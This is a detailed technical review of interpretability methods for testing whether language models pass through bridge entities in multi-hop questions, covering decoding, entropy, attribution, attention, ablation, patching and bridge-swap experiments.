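If a model works hop by hop, each entity in the chain should appear in an earlier layer than the next. The clearest support comes from small models trained to answer multi-hop questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* describes a GPT-2 model that learned facts about invented people and then answered questions with up to four relations, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Its accuracy on new four-hop questions was 100% after training on about two million of them, and 6.3% after training on half as many.

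Linear probes could recover all four entities of a chain, including the answer, from the last token before the output, but they did poorly at earlier tokens. To check whether the model used this information, researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a question whose chain differed in only one entity. Changing the first entity had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and the remaining entities followed in order in later layers.

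This shows that a transformer can learn to follow a chain layer by layer, but it's weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which aren't trained on two million questions in a single format. The questions also name the starting person last, so there are hardly any positions before the answer where the bridge entity could appear.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for the same order in general-purpose models and often didn't find it. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, keeping those for which the model answered the full question and every single hop correctly. They looked at the last token of the starting entity's name and at the last token of the question. For Llama 3 8B, the average first layers were:

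| Hops | First bridge, at the starting entity | Answer, at the last token | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

In four-hop questions, the answer was decodable before the first bridge on average, which a strict hop-by-hop process does not allow. In two-hop questions, the averages are in the expected order, but more than a third of individual questions had the reverse order. The last column covers only questions in which both entities were decodable, including 116 four-hop questions.

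The evidence for the reversal of the averages is limited. The reversal doesn't occur in GPT-J, where the average layers for four hops were 5.4 for the bridge and 9.5 for the answer. Liu and colleagues also filtered out decoded texts barely related to the question, because Patchscopes can produce common names, such as country names, more or less at random from early layers. In Llama 3 8B, filtering reduced the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the filter.

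The choice of positions could also make the bridge look late. In "where Billy Giles died", for instance, a test that covers only "Giles" and the end of the question would not detect a bridge that appears on time at "died".

There is a further reason why the answer might show up early. By the last token the model has read the whole question, so it can guess a likely answer from the wording without following the chain. Liu and colleagues make this part of their own account, which they call probabilistic recall and extraction. Early feedforward layers bring up many related entities at once, including ones from late in the chain, and attention in later layers then selects among them. They write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* as a sum over possible paths π:

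$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{\pi}P(\pi\mid x)\,P(a\mid \pi,x).$$

One path goes through every bridge entity, and another leads directly to the answer. On this view, researchers see the hop-by-hop order when the first path dominates.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the early guess matters by disturbing hidden states at different positions. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens hurt the correct answer more than disturbing the starting entity did, especially for long chains. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model and the one with the clearest inversion, disturbing those layers hurt much less than disturbing the starting entity. So the early guess seems to influence weaker models most.

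The sum over paths is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any order of appearance. But a mixture of paths does match one case that has been traced in detail. In 2025, a team at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, which splits the model's activity into features that people can label and estimates how much each feature contributes to the others and to the output.

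One path in the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses the bridge. Both paths were active in the same answer, so a model can use the bridge and the shortcut together. The graph describes a simplified replacement for the original model, and Dallas is a single example, but the team swapped the features in the original model.

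### How often models succeed from memory

Results on the SOCRATES dataset show how much success depends on the kind of bridge. Yang and colleagues gave its shortcut-resistant questions to 41 models and required an immediate answer. Among questions whose single facts the model knew, these were the success rates of the two best models:

| Bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.4% | 7.6% |
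| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 92.8% overall, so it had the knowledge. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because their training data more often present facts about countries together. The average score across models was about three times as high on a version of the dataset without the protections against shortcuts.

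In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also recovered the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This is one of the few comparisons in which the type of question with more readable bridges is also answered correctly more often, although it does not show that one causes the other.

Yang and colleagues could search the complete training data of one model, OLMo 7B. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point without ever seeing the starting entity and the answer in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some stage of training, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. So models can combine facts that they have never seen together, but this small one rarely did.

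*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* uses made-up facts. Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o learned who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. For 450 chains of two facts, the training also included the two-hop questions. On the other 243, all four models could recall the single facts and usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

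The team then tried to help Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the facts would be available in the right order. This didn't help. If the wrong order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half the questions even with the facts placed in layers at random. The team also added a training objective that rewarded the model when the bridge was readable at its description, in one version by vocabulary projection, but this didn't help either. That objective targets nearly the same quantity as the entity recall score, so its failure is a reason not to treat a readable bridge as sufficient for the second hop.

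Yet the same models succeeded when the two made-up facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only one fact was made up. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts about abstract entities and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. Vocabulary projections showed the bridge entity by layer 5. The model could answer new questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers formed the bridge correctly.

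According to Zhang and colleagues, the upper layers had never learned to look up such a fact. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Sharing weights between the top four and bottom four layers, and running the model twice, let it answer every type of question. The explanation would also fit the Python example, since a model has presumably seen the creator of Python mentioned in many contexts during pretraining.

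Recent models do much better than those in SOCRATES. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions from memory without written reasoning, while GPT-4 managed 9.7% and 3.9% of the same questions. Many of the questions had numbers as bridges. For example, one asked which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, where the bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. Every model in that comparison scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, but GPT-6 Astra has since done much better on similar tests.

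Gemini's figures come from a prompt that counted from 1 to 300 after the question. Without these filler tokens, the model scored 46% and 18%. The filler tokens contain no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute after reading the question. If a bridge appears only at one of those positions, a decoding experiment that stops at the end of the question will miss it.

### When the bridge's name is already in the prompt

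When the prompt includes documents, the bridge entity is easier to decode from hidden states, but decoding it is weaker evidence that the model inferred it. In the *Princeps Pastorum* example, a vocabulary projection at "Pastorum" may favour "John" just because models tend to repeat names that have already appeared. The passage on *Evangelii praecones* could raise the score for "Pius" in the same way, even if the model hasn't worked out who wrote either letter.

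The remedy, as with attention scores, is to change which letter the question asks about, or which pope the passage names as the letter's author, and see whether the recall scores for the two popes change accordingly.

Patchscopes has an advantage in this setting because its second prompt doesn't contain the documents, so the decoder can't copy John XXIII from a passage. But the decoder may have learned who wrote *Princeps Pastorum* in training, so a hit could come from the title and that knowledge. Using an invented letter by an invented author would rule this out.

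The timing found in closed-book studies probably doesn't apply when a model reads the facts in a passage. When a model recalls Stevie Wonder from facts stored in its layers, the bridge can appear within the first quarter of those layers. A model reading about John XXIII has to retrieve his name with attention, and the heads in Qwen3-4B that track described entities are in layers 18 to 22 of 36. Looking for the bridge at "Pastorum" only in early layers could therefore miss it.

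The main explanation for closed-book failures also applies less directly when the second fact is in the biography, because the model doesn't need to have stored it in a late layer. This may be why made-up facts were easy to combine once they appeared in the prompt. But if the description only steers later attention towards the name, as He and colleagues' copying experiments suggest it might, "Pastorum" could be essential to the answer even though no decoder finds John XXIII there.

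## Uncertainty and attribution scores

Unlike attention weights and decoded hidden states, which describe what happens inside the model, uncertainty and attribution scores start from its output. They estimate the model's uncertainty about that output and which parts of the text contributed to it. Both are easiest to relate to a bridge entity when the model writes out its reasoning, because the output then includes the bridge's name.

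### Surprisal and entropy

Suppose the model has read the passages and the question, and has written "The author of *Princeps Pastorum* was Pope". It now gives every possible next token *x* a probability *p*(*x*). The surprisal *s* of a token and the entropy *H* of the whole prediction, both in bits, are

$$s(x)=-\log_2 p(x),\qquad H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability. Some invented examples:

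| Position | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| After "was Pope" | "John" 0.97, "Pius" 0.02, "Paul" 0.01 | 0.22 bits |
| After "was Pope", if the model can't tell which pope wrote the letter | "John" 0.50, "Pius" 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Start of the next sentence | "He", "John", "Since", "According" 0.25 each | 2 bits |

In the first row, "John" has a surprisal of 0.04 bits, while "Pius" would have had 5.6 bits. An entropy of 2 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

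The entropy relevant to the bridge is measured at "Pope", just before the name. After "John", the next token could still be "XXIII" or "Paul", so averaging entropy over the whole name can hide one uncertain token among several certain ones.

A left-to-right model also predicts the tokens it reads, so researchers could compute the surprisal of "John" in the passages. But if the question comes after the passages, these predictions can't reflect it, and neither can the hidden states there. And if the model answers with just "Vatican City", it never writes the bridge's name, so researchers can measure only its uncertainty about the answer.

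### Connectives, errors and copied names

In written reasoning, the most uncertain tokens are often words that open a new step. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on maths word problems. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "For", "Given", "Since", "First" and "According". A sentence can begin in many ways that all lead to the same answer, so high entropy at "Since" doesn't have to mean that the model is unsure of any fact.

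Points where a model is uncertain may matter for the outcome. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a model's hidden state whenever the entropy of its next-token predictions rose more than four standard deviations above the average for the previous 25 tokens. The threshold was relative to recent tokens because normal entropy levels differ between models. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 49.3% to 61.3%. The method would miss a name that the model copies with near certainty, even if much of the later reasoning depends on it.

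Entropy also tends to rise where reasoning goes wrong. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a small model's solutions to competition problems into short segments and had a stronger model mark the invalid segments. Average entropy jumped where the reasoning first failed. Because the measure averages over a segment, it can't show whether the uncertain token was a name, a number or a connective.

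The closest evidence on names comes from *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. In one of its tasks, each person in a list either flips a coin or doesn't, and the model has to go through the list in sequence to find the coin's final state. With 50 people, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name. Across the paper's tasks, wrong predictions at the most error-prone positions often had higher entropy than correct ones.

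However, entropy was only a rough guide to these errors. The paper's correction method, which switches off an attention head when entropy passes a threshold, raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B over seven tasks by 6.8 points. When the method was given the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose by almost 20 points, from 41.7% to 61.3%.

The people in the coin task are items on a list, not bridge entities, and none of these four studies reports entropy at bridge names in questions answered from documents. Entropy at those names is likely to be low when the model succeeds. If the passage states who wrote *Princeps Pastorum*, few plausible continuations remain after "was Pope", as in the first row of the table. Higher entropy there would more likely indicate a problem, such as the model splitting probability between Pius XII and John XXIII.

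So a bridge can be essential to the answer without having a high uncertainty score. Low entropy doesn't identify the bridge either, because many unimportant tokens are just as predictable, and entropy can also be low when a model copies the wrong pope's name.

A change in surprisal is more informative. Suppose "John" has a surprisal of 0.04 bits when the prompt includes the passage on the letter, and 3 bits when it doesn't. The difference of 2.96 bits is a simple attribution score that measures how much the passage helped the model predict the name.

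### Deletion, gradients and attention

That calculation gives a deletion score, which is the fall in an output's log probability when researchers remove or mask part of the text. The score can miss redundant evidence. If the biography also mentions that John XXIII wrote *Princeps Pastorum*, removing either document may lower the log probability only a little, although removing both would lower it a lot. Scoring every token this way also takes one run of the model per token.

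A gradient score measures how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token, but the score can differ from the effect of removing the token. Once the model is nearly certain of "John", small changes hardly affect its prediction, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the token that made the model certain.

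Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as masked text, to the real text. For token *i*, the score is

$$A_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}F\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here *e* stands for the token vectors of the real text, *e′* for those of the baseline, and *F* for the log probability of the output. If the baseline replaces every token, the scores add up to the difference in *F* between the two texts.

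Gradients can also connect attribution with uncertainty. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes them for a single token's score, the whole predicted distribution, or the model's uncertainty. Researchers could use the uncertainty gradients to look for passages that make the model more certain of the bridge entity's name.

Attention-based scores follow information through the model and estimate how much of it came from each token. The simplest use one head's attention weights, as AttnAttrib does. Others take account of the vectors that attention moves. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, score a contribution *z* to a vector *y* by

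$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\big),$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If *y* is (3, 1) and *z* is (2, 0), removing *z* shrinks the sum from 4 to 2, so *z* scores 2. A contribution that points the other way, such as (−1, 0), scores zero. The measure therefore can't show that a passage about Pius XII made "John" less likely. It also describes how information moved, which may differ from what would happen if the token were missing.

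### Why attribution stops at the written bridge

Suppose the model writes, "John XXIII wrote *Princeps Pastorum*. He died in Vatican City. Answer: Vatican City." If researchers mask the passage about *Princeps Pastorum* but keep the written reasoning, the probability of the final answer hardly changes, because the reasoning already names the pope and the place where he died.

The passage's low score correctly reflects how little the answer depends on the passage once the reasoning has been written. It doesn't show that the model could have found John XXIII without the passage. To test that, researchers could mask the passage and let the model write its reasoning again, but the wording may change, which makes individual tokens harder to compare.

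Pan and colleagues measured attribution in Qwen3 8B on a task that requires finding several items in a long text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning, but the share of attribution on the text to be searched was 19% when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned in writing first.

They also ranked the input tokens alone and checked what share of the relevant ones were in the top 10%. This share fell from 26% to 9%, about what random ranking would give. So the written reasoning took up more of the total score and also made the ranking of the input tokens worse. Rescaling the input tokens' scores to add up to 1 wouldn't fix the ranking, because it leaves their order unchanged.

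### Tracing the reasoning back to the documents

Recursive attribution deals with this by treating the written reasoning as something to explain in turn. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, would work like this on the *Princeps Pastorum* question:

1. Attribute the answer "Vatican City" to all the earlier text. Most of the score goes to the written reasoning.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, and weight each of its tokens by its score from the first step. If the answer relied heavily on "John XXIII", that name counts for more than "was".
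3. Attribute this weighted target to the text that came before it, including the passages.
4. Multiply the new scores by the share that the reasoning received in the first step, and add them to the original scores.

With invented numbers:

| Text | Score from the answer | Score from the reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on *Princeps Pastorum* | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.30 |
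| Biography of John XXIII | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16 |
| Written reasoning | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 left to trace |

The passage on the letter goes from almost nothing to the same score as the biography. Repeating the procedure would trace the remaining 0.24. For *K* repetitions, the final scores of the input tokens are

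$$w_{\text{final}}=w^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Big)w^{(k)},$$

where $w^{(k)}$ contains the input tokens' scores at step *k* and $\rho_j$ is the share that went to the reasoning at step *j*.

FlashTrace is fast because it adds the vectors of all the target tokens, using the weights from the previous step, and attributes the sum in a single pass. For a 5,000-token target, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest of the other methods took more than 38 minutes. It is slightly less accurate than tracing every token separately.

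Adding the tokens together also hides which document supported which word. In the table, the passage on the letter scores 0.30, but that could reflect the name "John XXIII" or the repeated title of the letter. A better way to study the bridge would be to score the passages against the written name alone and compare the one on *Princeps Pastorum* with the one on *Evangelii praecones*.

### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace on multi-hop questions

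Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid recursion by explaining the whole response at once. They run the model twice on the same written response, once with the original prompt and once with the relevant part of it masked. The quantity to explain is

$$\Delta F=\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x_1,y_{<t})-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x_0,y_{<t}),$$

where $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ the masked one, and $y_t$ the response token at step *t*. Because the sum includes "John XXIII" in the written reasoning, the passage on the letter can score highly even if it has no further effect on "Vatican City".

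DeltaTrace divides this difference among the masked tokens by working backwards through the model. At each operation it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of the gradient at one point. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace credits the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the weight with its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The two credits add up to the full change of 1.6.

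The resulting scores can be positive or negative. In one example, a passage mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which name is relevant, similar to the choice between two popes. Signed scores could show that the distractor made the response less likely, which FlashTrace's scores can't.

Both papers tested their methods on HotpotQA and on variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of assignments such as "b = a" and "c = b". The table gives the percentage of evidence that each method found with Qwen3 8B. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the layers, and Information Flow Routes follows contributions through attention. Neither method uses recursion.

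| Task | Tested by | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, two links | Pan and colleagues | 70 | 21 | 14 | – |
| | Liang and colleagues | 72 | 83 | 81 | 94 |
| Variable tracking, four links | Pan and colleagues | 76 | 23 | 25 | – |
| | Liang and colleagues | 68 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| HotpotQA | Pan and colleagues | 38 | 19 | 27 | – |
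| | Liang and colleagues | 75 | 88 | 85 | 85 |

Recursion has a very large advantage on variable tracking in Pan and colleagues' tests, but none in Liang and colleagues' tests of the same tasks. Liang and colleagues had no reason to favor the two older methods, so the advantage probably depends on how researchers set up the comparison. One likely factor is that Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, so high scores on the question or the instructions could not push the evidence down the ranking.

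The HotpotQA rows aren't directly comparable. Pan and colleagues measured the share of evidence tokens ranked in the top 10% of tokens, which would be about 10% for a random ranking. Even on this measure, the best method without recursion, which isn't in the table, found 34%, compared with 38% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues selected whole sentences, up to 30% of the text, and counted a question as a success only if the selection included every supporting fact. They also made the whole response the target for this test, which leaves less for recursion to recover.

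AttnLRP and DeltaTrace differ by a single question, on a set of only 48 HotpotQA questions. There was a larger gap between DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on a newer model, Qwen3.5 9B, where DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts for 46 questions and FlashTrace for 28.

Both papers also masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark, and FlashTrace did better than the older methods. This is evidence that high scores mark text that matters to the response, but, as with attention to whole documents, not that they mark the bridge in particular.

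### Conversations with agents

The case for recursion is clearest in conversations where a model acts as an agent, calling tools and building on its own earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". That claim relies on an earlier message in which the assistant worked out that the customer was eligible. That message relied on the customer's health reason and an insurance record the assistant had looked up.

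Ordinary attribution gave its highest score to the confirmation that the booking had been cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist instead selects up to three earlier turns, attributes each to still earlier ones, and continues until it reaches content from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the message that called the tool.

Without recursion, fewer than 20% of the true source turns two steps back from the claim received any score. Recursion raised this to more than 50%, and the share was also above 50% at every other distance. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so a turn without a score presumably wasn't selected. On customer-service conversations, recursion raised the average share of original sources found by the two best attention methods from 18% to 87%. Recursion also returns more turns, which makes it easier to include the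 right ones, but a measure that penalises wrong turns improved greatly too.

Much of this improvement is weak evidence about the model's internals. Tang and colleagues also applied recursion to a method that only compares the meaning of the texts, and it raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77%. Other language models produced the reference answers, although people checked a sample. High scores therefore show agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from, not with the model's computation.

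The result also concerns whole turns in conversations with many tool calls, rather than names in a prompt. It applies most directly to an agent that searches for the author of *Princeps Pastorum*, reports John XXIII, and then searches for his place of death.

Following only the strongest links can miss evidence that reaches the answer along many weak ones. For example, one route with links of 0.4 and 0.3 contributes 0.12, while ten routes, each with links of 0.2 and 0.1, together contribute 0.20. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all routes, giving longer ones less weight. In an example from a model that answers questions about images, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest route and 2nd over all routes.

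This is one selected example, but the same could happen to a bridge entity. Written reasoning may refer to John XXIII as "the pope", "he" and "his", so his influence on the answer could be spread over many words.

### The right path and a wrong answer

Attribution that concentrates on the right facts doesn't necessarily mean the model answers correctly. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* tested this on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Bob is a yerpus and that every yerpus is a zumpus, among many irrelevant facts, and then ask which of two categories Bob belongs to. The intermediate categories are the bridges.

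Unlike the other models in this section, this one was a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over many steps. Its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It had only 355 million parameters. The study used integrated gradients to compare how much each fact supported the correct option with how much it supported the wrong one.

The share of positive attribution on the correct path exceeded chance by 0.150 for 286 right answers and by 0.138 for 69 wrong ones. The share distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. It isn't entirely clear whether the figure for wrong answers measures support for the correct option or for the option the model chose, but in either case a high share on the correct path did not guarantee a right answer.

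The comparison leaves out 145 responses in which the model named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't among the options. These may be the cases where the model lost the reasoning path entirely, so the result doesn't show that attribution stays intact in every failure.

Even when the model answered correctly, attribution tended to rise from the first fact in the path to the one that contained the answer. An early bridge may therefore get a lower score than a later fact simply because it is further from the answer.

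## Testing whether the model uses the bridge entity

Suppose attention, decoding and attribution scores are all higher for John XXIII than for Pius XII when a model answers the *Princeps Pastorum* question. To conclude that the model reasoned through John XXIII, we also have to assume that:

1. the scores depend on the question, and not on how often his name occurs or where it appears in the prompt;
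2. the information behind the scores identifies John XXIII, and not just "a pope";
3. the model uses that information to find his place of death;
4. the answer comes from this lookup, and not from memory or a guess.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the scores stay high. When Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document, attention to the last-hop document hardly changed. The small diffusion model sometimes gave wrong answers to category puzzles even when attribution was higher for the correct path. To check the later assumptions, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

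### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output before they studied bridge entities in large language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. A single attention layer averaged the words' hidden states to produce a prediction.

If attention explains the prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients or the effect of deleting the word. Jain and Wallace compared how these measures rank words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.25 on artificial questions that need one supporting fact and −0.02 on questions that need two. The two-fact questions are the closest to multi-hop questions, but the network answered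 only 65% of them correctly, so it may not have learned to connect the facts.

The agreement is probably weak partly because each word's hidden state also contains information about its neighbours. In a simpler model that processed every word separately, τ was 0.68 on the two-fact questions. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so they have the same problem.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Moving the weight to words such as "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts and concluded that an attention heatmap can't show that the highlighted words caused the prediction.

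Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights separately for each text and inserted them into the model, while a real network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

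They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 96.4 to 96.0, so altered attention could hardly have changed the predictions. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's alternatives did. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores on two of the four datasets:

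| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes in hospital notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 69.9 | 88.8 |
| Original network | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 50.3 | 70.0 |

The original weights were the most useful here, so they contained information about which words mattered. On a dataset about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer an explanation that makes sense to people without being a faithful account of how the model reached its output.

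A plausible attention heatmap is not evidence that the model used the highlighted words, and a good test changes attention within a working model on a task that needs attention. These points from the two papers still apply, even though neither paper settles what attention means in a transformer with hundreds of heads and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test question answering.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran such a test on transformers with up to 3 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve overall. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, though they also looked for effects at 40 to 90 positions. The result also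 concerns function words, not names. Extra attention can help in some cases, since Ye and colleagues improved accuracy by raising attention to relevant tokens.

### Ablation, patching and amplification

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. If removing a head makes the right answer less likely, the head was contributing something, but it might contribute just as much to questions without a bridge. A fair test therefore needs a comparison task. When Liu and colleagues ablated the addressing heads, their comparison task was answering questions that named the bridge.

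An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same job, removing only one may change little, even though removing both changes a lot.

Blocking attention from the colon after "Answer" to "Pastorum" might have no effect even if the model identified John XXIII at "Pastorum", because the tokens in between could pass the information on. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives a similar example from a model that reads a letter from one of several panels in an image. Information about which panel to read travels from a word for a shape to the colon at the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked the colon's attention to that word, 99.7% of answers stayed the same. When they instead stopped the tokens in between from attending to it, 90.6% stayed the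 same, so either route is usually enough by itself.

Interventions can also put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Setting a head's output to zero can do this, and replacing the output with its average over many prompts reduces the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict rule that the interventions used to define an attribution score are valid only if the model's training included the altered states. Most ablations of ordinary language models would fail this rule. They still have some value, but the damage they cause may be partly due to how unusual the altered state is.

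Activation patching can give more specific evidence because researchers can check for a particular new answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), a model follows a chain of facts about made-up words and writes out each step. The experimenters change one fact so that a step leads to a different entity, then copy the internal states for that entity into the original run. They count the step as used only if the model gives the answer that follows from the new entity. If the patch merely disrupted the model's processing, the model would be unlikely to give that answer.

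The design includes two controls. In one, the experimenters copy in the changed entity's states at the fact in the prompt, where a change should affect the answer. In the other, they copy in the states of an entity from an unrelated problem that the prompt doesn't mention, to check that the effect is specific to the intended entity.

Zhang and colleagues use the opposite kind of patch in their eight-layer transformer, replacing the bridge's hidden state with a state for the same entity from a different fact. If the second hop depends only on which entity the state represents, the answer should stay the same. For the *Princeps Pastorum* question, a state for John XXIII taken from a question about another of his letters should still lead to Vatican City, while one for Pius XII should not.

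However, a patch copies everything in a hidden state. A late-layer state from a run about Pius XII may already contain his place of death. If it does, a change in the answer would not be evidence about the second hop. Patching several layers helps separate the bridge from the answer.

Amplification multiplies a component's output by a number greater than 1. If this corrects wrong answers, the component can help with those questions, but its weak output may not have caused the errors. Similarly, turning up the volume can make a speaker easier to understand even when the problem is background noise.

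### The bridge-swap test

The most direct test of whether the answer depends on the bridge is to change the bridge in the documents. For the *Princeps Pastorum* question, the two prompts would look like this:

| | Original prompt | Swapped prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Author named in the passage on the letter | John XXIII | Pius XII |
| Biography of John XXIII | died in Vatican City | unchanged |
| Biography of Pius XII | died in Castel Gandolfo | unchanged |
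| Question | Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die? | unchanged |
| Answer that follows from the documents | Vatican City | Castel Gandolfo |

If replacing the author named in the first passage changes the model's answer from "Vatican City" to "Castel Gandolfo", the answer depends on that author. If the model still answers "Vatican City", it may have answered from memory, guessed from the word "letter", or identified the new author but failed at the second hop.

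Each prompt must contain both biographies. If the swapped prompt contained only the biography of Pius XII, a model could answer "Castel Gandolfo" by finding the only place of death mentioned, and the test would count this shortcut as a success.

The edit must also be consistent with other facts. *Princeps Pastorum* is dated November 1959, but Pius XII died in 1958, so a model trained on these dates may reject the swapped passage. John XXIII's biography might also list the letter among his works. *CRiT-QA* deals with such problems by rewriting whole passages. A language model first changes the chain of facts, carrying each new bridge into the next hop, then rewrites the documents to match. Made-up letters and authors would be safer still, because the model could not have learned anything about them that conflicts with the passages.

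As an invented example, suppose researchers run the test on 100 questions and the model answers 70 of the originals correctly. After the swap, 50 of those 70 answers change to the new correct answer, 12 stay the same and 8 become something else. The answer therefore changes with the bridge entity in 71% of the 70 cases. The 12 unchanged answers may come from shortcuts or memory, so the researchers should check them. As a control, they should also change a name in a distractor passage, such as the author of *Evangelii praecones*. This change should not affect the answers.

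*THOR* (2026) includes a complementary edit that breaks the chain without creating a new one. In its example, one passage gives a person's employer, and another gives the city where that company has its headquarters. The edit removes or replaces the connecting company but keeps the phrase "headquartered in" followed by the city. A model that still names the city has matched the wording without a valid connection. In our example, the passage on the letter would name John XXIII, but the only biography would be that of Pius XII, so a model that answered "Castel Gandolfo" would be using a shortcut.

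These edits give the model ordinary text, so they avoid many of the problems with unnatural internal states. But they don't show where in the model the bridge matters. In Guo and colleagues' toy task, for example, a sequential query and a double induction head would both change the answer to match the swap, even though only the sequential query makes the question attend to the bridge.

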